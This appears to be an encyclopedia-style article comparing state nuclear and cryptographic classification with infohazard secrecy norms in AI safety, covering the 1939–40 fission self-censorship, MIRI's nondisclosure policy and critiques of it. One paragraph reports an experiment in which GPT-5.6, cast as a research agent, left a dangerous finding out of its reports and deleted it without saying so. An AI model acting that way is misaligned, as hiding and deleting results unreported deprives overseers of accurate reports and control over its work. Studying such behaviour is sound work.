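# State nuclear and cryptographic secrecy compared with infohazard norms in AI safety

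## State classification and private secrecy norms in AI safety

Since the Second World War, governments have given unusual protection to knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons and how to make and break codes. In the United States, officials classify such information, decide who may see it, and can punish people who pass it on. Since the 2010s, some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe, have also withheld ideas they thought dangerous. Without official powers, they rely on promises and the fear of losing their reputation among colleagues.

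Some AI safety researchers cite as a precedent the physicists who withheld results on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940 to keep them from Germany, before any law required it. Whether AI safety researchers can fairly claim that precedent is disputed.

### What an infohazard is

The AI safety community calls dangerous knowledge an "infohazard", short for "information hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. False information, such as a bogus claim that a drug is safe, falls outside the definition. Bostrom used the term for the risk, but people now usually use "infohazard" for the information itself.

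Bostrom's "Information Hazards" sorts hazards partly by what passes from one person to another. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon or the genome of a lethal pathogen. A bare idea can be dangerous too. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Demonstrating that something is possible also helps rivals, because it shows them that the search can succeed. Someone can even raise the risk by drawing attention to an idea already in print. Clumsy suppression often backfires partly because a rival who notices the effort to hide something may conclude that it is valuable.

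Within AI safety, "infohazard" has two senses that are easy to confuse. The staff of Conjecture, an AI safety startup, complained that people use it both for information that harms whoever hears it and for information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads. *Information Hazards*, a reference page on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the community talks, gives an idea that causes great mental harm as an example of the first and a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage as an example of the second.

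"Infohazard" can mean information that harms the person who learns it or information that endangers people collectively. A warning is often enough for the first kind, since people have reason to avoid an idea that might upset them. A recipe for a plague doesn't harm its reader, who may even profit from it, but it endangers everyone else, so somebody has to guard it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to the overlap in a July 2022 post whose title told people not to use "infohazard" for collectively destructive information. LessWrong lists it beside other posts whose titles use "exfohazard" instead, but the older word has remained in use. Only the collective sense matters for the comparison with governments, because they don't classify warhead drawings to protect the reader.

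### Classification, clearance and need to know

Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret, and it places legal duties on the people who hold it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, Franklin Roosevelt issued the first presidential classification order in March 1940. He relied on a 1938 statute about the security of military installations and equipment, although Congress had given no sign when it passed the statute that it expected a classification system. At the time, American physicists were still deciding for themselves what to publish about fission.

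The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the present US classification rules. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, still described them as the governing rules in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under the order, an authorised official may classify information only if the US government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it. The information must also concern one of the listed subjects, which include weapons systems, cryptology and weapons of mass destruction, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The severity of that damage determines the level: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials may not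 classify information to hide lawbreaking or save an agency from embarrassment. Most classified information is due for declassification after ten years by default and twenty-five at most, although the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer.

In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress created a separate legal category for nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data. D'Agostino (2021), introducing an interview with the historian Alex Wellerstein, explained that keeping the bomb secret seemed to require special legal treatment because the bomb poses a singular threat to humanity.

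A clearance is official permission to see classified information, which an agency grants after a background check. To get access, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that an official has determined that they need the particular information for a lawful government task. Under that rule, a warhead designer with a Top Secret clearance could not read about intercepted telegrams unless the work required it. People who break the rules can lose their access, lose their jobs, or face criminal charges.

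Under the ownership condition, officials cannot use the executive order to classify an alarming idea that an independent researcher develops without a government contract. Restricted Data can include privately developed information, but only about nuclear matters.

### Why safety research can produce capabilities ideas

AI safety researchers most often want to hide capabilities ideas, which are insights that make AI systems stronger or cheaper to train. Typical examples are a new technique that trains neural networks faster or a theory that leads to one. Conjecture's staff were certain that some of their employees would have such ideas, because research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, can also produce insights about how to make those systems stronger.

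The worry is strongest for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers debated it at length in the comments on the LessWrong post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. One commenter imagined a tool that explained AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, so well that a person could reproduce its method for choosing moves in ordinary handwritten code. Such a tool would help greatly with alignment, but it would also help anyone who wanted to build stronger systems. The commenter doubted that many deep insights would help with only one of these. In this view, it is "all one tech tree", just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for bombs and reactors.

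Others were unpersuaded. One replied that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing helps the smaller group far more, and that interpretability had not yet done much for capabilities in practice. The same commenter argued that a physicist with a specific reason to think fission research could produce a bomb should perhaps stay silent, but that withholding physics in general because it might vaguely help a bomb-maker changes almost nothing. A third participant answered that the scientists who studied fission had not been working on weapons either, and guessed that publishing norms across the field could change the speed of capabilities progress by something like 10 percent. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement, and one seems hard to obtain because the influence of a published idea may become clear only years later.

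### The people who keep these secrets

The community is small. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, adopted a policy in 2018 of keeping its results internal unless it decided to release them. Conjecture wrote an internal infohazard policy and published it, partly so that other organisations could copy or correct it. The community also includes independent researchers who post on LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. The same people are often involved. For example, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, both commented on Conjecture's policy and were on its provisional list of outsiders to consult before making private work public.

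Many of the norms are informal, and in September 2020 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for firmer ones in a post titled "Needed: AI infohazard policy". Much of the advice in circulation is to weigh how potent and how rare the information is. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, collected this advice in a digest of the community's writing. Potency means how many people the information could affect, how badly and for how long. If it is low, the researcher can share the information. If it is high, the researcher should consider rarity, meaning whether other people already have the information or soon will. Secrecy makes sense mainly for information that is both potent and rare. Where many others are about to find the same thing, the advice is to focus on controlling what people do with it. Instead of staying silent, a researcher can also tell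 a few trusted people or publish only a harmless part.

All of this differs from the ordinary secrecy of AI companies. Bostrom noted that exclusive information is central to the business of many firms, which guard it with patents, nondisclosure agreements, physical security and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. A company that finds a cheaper way to train a model hides the method from its rivals and uses it to protect its lead. A safety researcher who finds the same method and follows the norm hides it so that nobody uses it yet. This secrecy is meant to protect the public, and the researcher gives up whatever the method might have earned.

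Secrecy for safety and secrecy for commercial advantage can look identical from outside. A missing paper does not reveal why it was withheld, and a single organisation may have both motives. Conjecture is itself a company, and asks its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements. In the LessWrong comments, one participant suspected that the interpretability team at the AI developer Anthropic was under pressure to produce insights useful to the rest of the firm, while another thought the team chose its research with almost complete freedom.

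An essay in Nonlinear's digest argues that secrecy slowly corrupts government projects. One of the digest's compilers asked why private firms, which also hide their work, do not deteriorate in the same way. Florian Dorner, commenting on the digest, suggested that firms have a strong profit incentive, while success in government is much harder to measure. By that reasoning, a nonprofit that withholds its safety research has a similar problem, because it has no sales to show whether the hidden work is any good.

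### Why the comparison is disputed

Critics call the AI safety community insular, and some call it a cult, partly because of its secrecy. A group does resemble a closed sect in at least one respect when its members hold knowledge they consider too dangerous for outsiders and decide among themselves who may hear it. Members of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that overlaps heavily with AI safety, have also raised concerns. In a survey of them, a few respondents said that certain groups were far more cautious about infohazards than experts in the relevant fields thought necessary, and that this caution harmed the community.

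Defenders answer that nuclear physicists and government cryptographers kept secrets too, and nobody takes this as proof that they belonged to a cult. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but resembling the nuclear establishment does not by itself clear anyone of the charge, because state secrecy can also confer status and a sense of belonging. Bostrom quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on a culture in which "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". Wellerstein, in the interview with D’Agostino, compared the rituals of government secrecy to those of fraternities and masonic lodges, which make members feel that they belong to a select group and control more than they do.

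People who compare state secrecy with infohazard norms tend to take one of four positions. Defenders of the norms hold that AI safety researchers are doing what the fission physicists did in 1939–40, seeing a danger before governments do and agreeing among themselves to keep quiet. Critics hold that private secrecy mostly shields weak ideas from criticism and closes the group to outsiders. A third group follows the example of the academic cryptographers of the 1970s, who published over objections from the National Security Agency, the US government's code-making and code-breaking service. This group thinks researchers should publish even when a state objects. A fourth group agrees that some AI findings are too dangerous to publish but does not want private groups to choose which ones. It would put those findings under state control, with official clearances and legal penalties.

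Much of the disagreement is about whether the clearances, penalties and rights of appeal that come with legal authority achieve anything that a promise between colleagues cannot. Time also matters, because a would-be bomb-maker needs uranium or plutonium as well as an idea, whereas an AI developer who independently discovers a secret idea may need only computers that are already running. The remaining dispute is about how people who kept a secret could later show they were right, since it is far from clear what would count as evidence when the disaster they feared did not happen.

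## The view that AI safety secrecy follows the fission physicists of 1939–40

Defenders of infohazard norms point out that physicists, not governments, started nuclear secrecy. In 1939 and the first half of 1940, American physicists who withheld fission results mostly did so because a colleague had asked them to. No law required it, and those who refused faced only arguments from other physicists. On this view, withholding those results was more like an AI safety researcher deciding not to post an idea than like a government classifying a document.

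In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, a conversation Katja Grace recorded for MIRI in 2014, Wellerstein described how secrecy around fission developed. Individual physicists first censored themselves, and then the physics journals censored the whole community. Civilian officials took over next, and when the Army took charge of the bomb project, it brought in the military secrecy now associated with nuclear weapons. The change took from 1939 to 1943, but only its opening stages, up to the summer of 1940, can serve as a precedent for AI safety norms.

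### Szilard's plan of 1935

The campaign began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to England to escape the Nazi persecution of Jews. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed it from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1933 Szilard began to think about a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron, one of the particles inside atomic nuclei, could make a nucleus it struck release two neutrons, those two could release four from other nuclei, and so on. The right material would then give off an enormous amount of energy. Szilard did not know which material would work, but he took out a patent and warned the British government that someone might build a bomb many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

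Szilard wanted his patent kept secret, but the British War Office (1935) saw no reason to do so after its research department heard him explain his ideas. He secured secrecy by transferring the application to the Navy, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

In 1935 Szilard also proposed a pact to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Physicists would share results from the dangerous area only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Szilard expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Lindemann later remembered a broader proposal, in which Szilard wanted scientists to agree not to help with any lethal use of chain reactions. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* reproduces the letter in which he described it to General Leslie Groves, the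 Army officer who ran the US bomb programme.

Leading British physicists were unreceptive to Szilard. They suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and they thought secrecy would corrupt science by cutting off open criticism. They also thought the chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the reactions Szilard then had in mind. Nobody yet knew about fission, which can sustain a chain reaction. Wellerstein told Grace that people who saw Szilard in 1934–35 as a kind of crank were perhaps right. An AI safety researcher who asks colleagues to keep quiet about an untested idea has the same difficulty, because at that stage it is hard to tell a visionary from a crank.

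### The failed pact of spring 1939

Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. If the splitting also released neutrons, uranium might sustain a chain reaction. He took his worry to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, whose response was "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions. Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

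On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was the most likely to make the same discovery. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be extremely dangerous in the hands of certain governments, and that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on the subject. But he presented the letter only as background to a cable he might send later. Two days afterwards Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot's collaborator Lew Kowarski recalled that the French assumed the idea had been abandoned: "We simply published." Their note in *Nature* appeared in mid-March and reported that fission releases neutrons.

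By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French note reached them, he decided there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, and a chain reaction depends on that number. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist.

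While Pegram thought it over, Szilard and his friends tried to build the pact. On 31 March, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a more careful version of the 1935 plan to Hans Halban, a friend of Weisskopf's on Joliot's team. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them until everyone was certain that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, they would share manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Because the journals would have the papers on file, physicists could still prove who had made a discovery first.

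Many people agreed. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also seen neutrons coming from uranium, promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also agreed.

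The French discussed the cable at length and refused. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. His team also expected nuclear power stations long before nuclear bombs, and if rivals published first, the money for that work might go elsewhere. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented promise, especially since the only people they knew to be promoting it were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Manuscripts passing around four countries would probably reach Germany anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had made the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be leaking.

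Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard explained that the Carnegie result was harmless, but Joliot still chose to publish. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account, the physicist Henry Smyth blamed the refusal on one letter that had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart probably comes closer to what the French were thinking, because he drew on Joliot's papers and Kowarski's recollections.

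On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. By the end of the month, according to Ord, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission and were starting a secret project. The news may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their academy. Pegram had meanwhile decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print. Weart judged that the secrecy effort had come "within an inch of success" before it failed disastrously.

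### Self-censorship in 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but physicists in the still-neutral United States continued. Szilard, with help from Albert Einstein, had prompted President Roosevelt to set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and hoped it would organise secrecy. He told Briggs that young physicists without a reputation should be compensated for not publishing, and suggested a special fund to top up their salaries.

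The committee did almost nothing. When it met on 27 April 1940, Szilard got a response only from Admiral Harold Bowen, who was attending as an observer. Bowen suggested that the physicists get together and impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary. This exchange is the best evidence in this history for the claim that private secrecy came before state secrecy, because Szilard asked the state to act and a naval officer told the scientists to do it themselves.

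Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper on the design of a nuclear reactor and asked the editor to hold it. In the spring Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which would show whether carbon could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but Pegram had second thoughts and persuaded Fermi to agree. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper, partly by implying that there was an official move to withhold such work, which was not yet true.

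Then, in its 15 June issue, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner predicted but had not seen its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. The leak did less damage than they feared because, by Ord's account, Soviet physicists did not notice the letter until their spies learned of plutonium three years later.

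Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist whom Szilard had won over, was already working on a remedy. Breit had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he argued for censorship at a meeting of its research council. Smyth put that meeting in April 1940, while Weart dated Breit's plan to around the beginning of June. The council formed a committee on publications, and Breit chaired its uranium subcommittee. He wrote to ask journal editors to send him doubtful papers before printing them. He mailed each paper to the subcommittee's members, then told the editor their decision. The subcommittee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of people working on fission. Breit told the editors that he expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

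Within a few weeks, sensitive American work on fission was no longer being published. Smyth congratulated the country's scientists on their complete cooperation with a "purely voluntary" arrangement. Weart slightly overstated the case when he wrote that the government took no part, since Smyth lists Briggs as a member of the subcommittee, and Briggs ran a federal agency and chaired the government's uranium committee.

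### What AI research shares with the physics of 1940

In 1939 hardly anyone could have done the work that Szilard wanted to hide. Counting fission neutrons took ingenuity, a strong source of radioactivity and an interest in chain reactions, and only the groups in Paris and New York were attempting it. By June 1940 the British and the French had already stopped publishing because of the war, so Breit needed to persuade only Americans, and his scheme covered nearly everyone in the country who might have published on fission. AI research is spread much more widely. Ord expects companies, and perhaps open academic projects, to develop technologies like AI, whereas national programmes developed the bomb. The AI safety community is small, and a promise among its researchers leaves the rest of the field free to publish the same idea.

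Breit's scheme worked through journal editors. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so one cooperative editor could stop a paper even if its author had never heard of Szilard. Nobody in AI has that control. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* noted that AI researchers routinely post their papers first on arXiv, a free online repository, without waiting for peer review. An employer can forbid its own staff to post, as MIRI roughly does, but it can't stop anyone else.

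The war persuaded physicists whom Szilard had failed to persuade. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". German troops were then pursuing what remained of the French army. Fear of Germany was not enough by itself, because American physicists had kept publishing for months after the war began. Ord lists the absence of a coming total war among the main ways newer technologies such as AI differ from the bomb. Many AI safety researchers believe the stakes are at least as high as in 1940, but they have to convince colleagues of the danger as well as the remedy, whereas Breit's colleagues could read about the danger in the newspaper.

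Breit's promise of later credit addressed the worry that Szilard had raised on behalf of younger physicists, and the promise was kept for Glenn Seaborg's group. After discovering plutonium in December 1940, the group sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war, as Jeremy Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*. AI safety could easily copy the practice of recording when withheld work was done. A researcher can publish a short digital fingerprint of a document, which reveals nothing about its contents but can be used later to prove that the document existed on that day. It would be harder to assure researchers that they will eventually be able to publish. The physicists could expect to publish when the war ended, but nobody can say when a capabilities idea will become safe.

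### MIRI's reasons for nondisclosure

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained its disclosure policy in a post that other staff helped to write. When MIRI released a result, the reason would usually be some specific benefit for safety. Soares said he was describing how he thought about the decision, not trying to prove that others should do the same.

MIRI's research aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, which means getting clear enough about basic concepts, such as optimisation, to think about them without talking nonsense. He worried that the same clarity might help people build stronger AI. Some insights might be like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. This makes the answer more trustworthy but never makes the calculation faster, so MIRI should spread such insights as widely as possible. Others might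 be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a picture of a cat but was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. Publishing those might speed up capabilities research. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind a given insight was, and he concluded that MIRI should delay publication, perhaps for a very long time.

Soares acknowledged that publishing would be less dangerous if developers were already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how they built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if little time remained.

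Another reason for secrecy was that researchers said it helped them think. Soares reported that many of them flinched away from new ideas because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas might help capabilities. When MIRI held retreats or set aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, researchers said that they thought more freely and that their brainstorming went further. They could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. These self-reports do not show whether the ideas were any better.

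Soares also argued that outsiders were missing little, since machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. He compared MIRI's current work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century physicist who discovered much about electromagnetism but could not put it into equations. Most scientists could safely ignore the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a compact theory. Soares added that writing for outsiders took time away from research, and MIRI was in a hurry.

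It is a little odd to withhold work both because it may be dangerous and because almost nobody can use it. Both reasons can hold if an idea is useless today but powerful in ten years, and Soares said that it can take a long time to see where an insight leads.

Soares said he expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved money. Visitors and outside researchers would give less feedback and get less help, and secrecy would create social difficulties and administrative chores. Soares hoped to offset some of the damage to hiring and was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, but he expected the other drawbacks in full. He also recognised that the longer MIRI waited, the more likely someone else was to duplicate the work. Jack Clark, then policy director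 at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful at least because it "generates data for the community about what the consequences are".

MIRI's policy goes further than the physicists did. Szilard wanted to hide particular results, such as the number of neutrons per fission, because he knew why they mattered. Breit's subcommittee reviewed each paper and cleared the harmless ones. MIRI withholds a result unless someone makes a case for releasing it, because it doubts that anyone can spot the dangerous ones in time. Szilard's pact would also have circulated manuscripts among laboratories in four countries, while Soares mentioned sharing with other closed safety groups only as a later option.

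### How AI safety writers use Szilard

Soares did not rely on Szilard's example in explaining the policy, but MIRI knew the story well. Its *New report* (2015) presented a 72-page study by Grace of whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and acted to reduce the risk. Grace credited him with several correct predictions and with keeping many sensitive results out of print, but found that the effort largely ended when Joliot refused. She thought he had probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

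Shorter retellings of the physicists' story tend to leave out the qualifications. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, a LessWrong post, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) introduce an experiment on AI models with Szilard, who, according to them, filed a secret patent to keep knowledge of the chain reaction from spreading. They gave several models the role of a research agent that had verified a dangerous finding and told them that its reports often leaked to the military. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the finding out of 93 per cent of its reports and deleted the result without reporting it in 57 per cent of the runs. Three other models rarely deleted it, and always said so when they did.

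The patent is an awkward example of secrecy because it is unclear why Szilard filed it. Wellerstein thinks he wanted the attention of the British authorities, because a secret military patent would force security officials and technical experts to look at the idea. Weart describes it as an attempt to control how others used the work. Grace could not tell whether Szilard wanted to hide the idea or advertise it to the military, and concluded that the patent achieved neither.

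Others in the same circles draw nearly the opposite lesson from Szilard. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats him as a cautionary tale because he and his colleagues pushed for an American bomb believing they were racing Germany, which decided against a comparable project in 1942. Its advice for AI includes being careful when people emphasise secrecy.

### One refusal and the reply to it

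Critics of the precedent can point out that the 1939 pact failed because one French laboratory, Joliot's, refused to keep quiet, even though leading physicists in America, Britain and Denmark supported it. A secret of this kind is lost when anyone who knows it publishes. If each laboratory independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the secret has about a 66 per cent chance of surviving with four laboratories and less than a 2 per cent chance with forty. This calculation understates the risk in the French case because laboratories influence one another. Joliot's team refused partly because it believed somebody else would publish anyway, and that sort of doubt spreads. AI has many more groups than fission did, and some of them have commercial reasons to publish or to build on what they find.

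One answer is that the French refusal was not inevitable. Weart thought that the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Instead they received a tentative letter, heard nothing more for nearly two months, and then received a cable from refugees. They had little reason to think the refugees spoke for anyone else. If this is right, the lesson for AI safety is to build agreements early and through people the whole field respects, which is roughly what advocates of firmer infohazard policies ask for.

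Defenders can also argue that late secrecy was still useful. Szilard failed to keep the neutron count secret, but a year later Pegram persuaded Fermi to withhold the carbon measurement, and Szilard persuaded Turner to hold back his paper on plutonium. Weart thought that publishing the carbon figure might have changed the course of the war, and he concluded of the whole episode that "late may be far better than never." Wellerstein adds that the failed pact started physicists thinking practically about secrecy and led to their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds. By this reasoning, an AI safety group should not give up on secrecy just because one idea has become public, since the next may matter more.

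The reply works only because there was a check before publication in 1940. Turner asked Szilard before publishing, and after June the editors asked Breit. McMillan and Abelson asked nobody, and their letter came out. An AI researcher who sees no danger in a result is in their position, and a private norm will not affect that person unless a colleague happens to raise it. Silence can also reveal information. Ord notes that in 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that prominent American physicists and chemists no longer appeared in the journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

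The physicists who set up the private review system expected it to be temporary, but it soon became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy, and much of what the project hid stayed hidden after the war. According to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard openly opposed the Army's rule against discussing anything beyond one's own assignment. Groves thought him troublesome at best and possibly an enemy agent, and in October 1942 drafted a letter proposing that the government intern him for the rest of the war.

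## The view that private secrecy shields weak ideas and closes the group

By the summer of 1940, physicists who withheld fission results had measurements to hide. Some people who have worked under infohazard norms say that AI safety researchers seldom have any. They think the norms mostly keep untested ideas secret, which prevents anyone from finding out that the ideas are weak.

The most detailed version of this criticism comes from an alignment researcher who worked at Conjecture. He entered the field believing that people should keep potentially dangerous ideas secret, but changed his mind after seeing how the norms worked in practice. He mostly assumed that his colleagues meant well, and blamed the damage on ordinary social habits.

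### Ideas that nobody tests

His main complaint is that a secret idea gets no feedback. No outsider can point out that it is already known or contains an obvious mistake. In machine learning, criticism is often not enough. Many clever ideas fail when tested and some that sounded foolish have worked very well, so somebody has to run the experiment. But alignment researchers who think they have found a way to make AI stronger have little desire to build it, and many lack the time or the skill.

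People who keep an idea secret also have little reason to check whether it is new. Searching the literature is tedious and seems pointless for an idea they don't intend to pursue. The critic had often heard people describe ideas as extremely dangerous. When they later told him what the ideas were, he recognised techniques that had been in print for years, with mixed evidence that they worked. People who never check come to think that dangerous ideas are easy to have, and so become more cautious about the next one.

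Academic publishing makes the mistake easier. Researchers can rarely publish a paper reporting that a simple idea failed, so an apparent gap in the literature may exist because several doctoral students tried the idea and gave up.

He also thinks the norms assume that a few exceptional people will solve alignment, while he expects it to take many people building on one another's work, as in other sciences. A common proposal is to let a small circle of trusted researchers see everything and give feedback. He thinks the circle would get more requests than it could handle, and that the people who are prominent when a field begins rarely supply most of its insights. Einstein was a patent clerk in 1905, and could have done little if professors at a few universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves. Likewise, if later advances in machine learning had been shared only with the experts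 of 2012, nearly everyone who has contributed since would have been shut out.

A defender of the norms might welcome that last example, since the norms are meant to slow machine learning. A critic would answer that they slow the wrong field, because alignment researchers hide their work while capabilities researchers have mostly shared theirs. Conjecture accepts part of this criticism in its internal infohazard policy, which lists the benefits of asking many people about one's work and describes 99 per cent of ideas as "brain food" whose whole value lies in sharing them.

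### Status and power

Secrecy can also reward people for exaggerating. Someone who hints at a dangerous idea appears clever for having had it and responsible for withholding it. If the idea stays secret, nobody can show that it was worthless. The critic compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against an asset, so its price stays too high. He also imagined a party of socialists who all claim to have ideas for billion-dollar companies but are too principled to found them.

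Inside an organisation, senior people see more of the secret material, and a place on a secret project becomes a sign of trust. Staff who can't describe their work to the person at the next desk can't talk problems through with them. Staff may also feel insulted when a colleague withholds an idea, because it implies that they might misuse it. The critic found that some people even hesitated to share published capabilities papers, which left alignment researchers less informed than everyone else.

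He also warned that people with bad intentions could abuse the norms. A leader could defend a decision by claiming that the reasons are too dangerous to share, or use secrecy to stop employees from telling each other about mistreatment and to threaten those who speak out. He gave no specific examples.

### When the critic would keep an idea secret

He still supported some secrecy, and wrote that someone who discovers how to train AI a hundred times faster should generally not share the method. Before keeping a less obvious idea secret, he wanted strong experimental evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and that it works on real systems at large scale. The idea should also be unknown to machine learning researchers and have no use for safety.

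Szilard could not have met that standard. When he wrote to Joliot in February 1939, nobody had published evidence that fission releases neutrons, and nobody achieved a chain reaction until December 1942. If physicists had waited for proof at full scale before keeping results secret, they would have published the carbon measurement and the plutonium prediction. The standard makes more sense for an idea that a researcher can try on a small model in an afternoon than for one that works only in combination with several others.

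Another alignment researcher made a similar objection on LessWrong. He argued that if human-level AI needs a different approach from today's systems, as the first rockets differed from aeroplanes, the early parts of that approach will perform worse than existing technology but may still be the most dangerous ideas around. He would also consider who is speaking, since a stranger's guess about the next breakthrough attracts little notice while a famous researcher's keynote might redirect the field. And if capabilities researchers are likely to find an idea soon anyway, he saw little harm in waiting for them, especially if it turns out to be wrong. That reply misses the part of the complaint about the person hiding the idea, who never learns that it was wrong, even if hiding it does the world little harm.

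The same respondent said his own experience had been quite different, partly because Conjecture worked closer to mainstream capabilities research than he did. The critic's observations may therefore describe some workplaces much better than others.

### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017. Her *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) also covers the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning. She left more than a year before MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, so her account describes secrecy as it was taking hold.

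According to Taylor, many of her colleagues moved to secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She and other researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

Colleagues also discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post that estimated when AI would be developed, because they thought a serious conversation about the subject among LessWrong's readers would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. Treating such a forecast as an infohazard stretches the idea a long way, because an estimate of when AI will be developed contains no instructions for building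 it. The forecast might attract money or talent to the field, but so might almost any public discussion of AI, including warnings about its risks.

In a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor argued that the secrecy had become impossible to evaluate. MIRI asked its employees and donors to accept large claims about its importance, but withheld the information needed to check them on the grounds that it was dangerous, and the evidence of whether it was dangerous was also secret. She also thought that the rules made researchers suspicious of their own and each other's motives. Soares had reported nearly the opposite, that researchers thought more freely when they knew nothing would leave the room. Both reports describe how secrecy felt, which may have varied from person to person.

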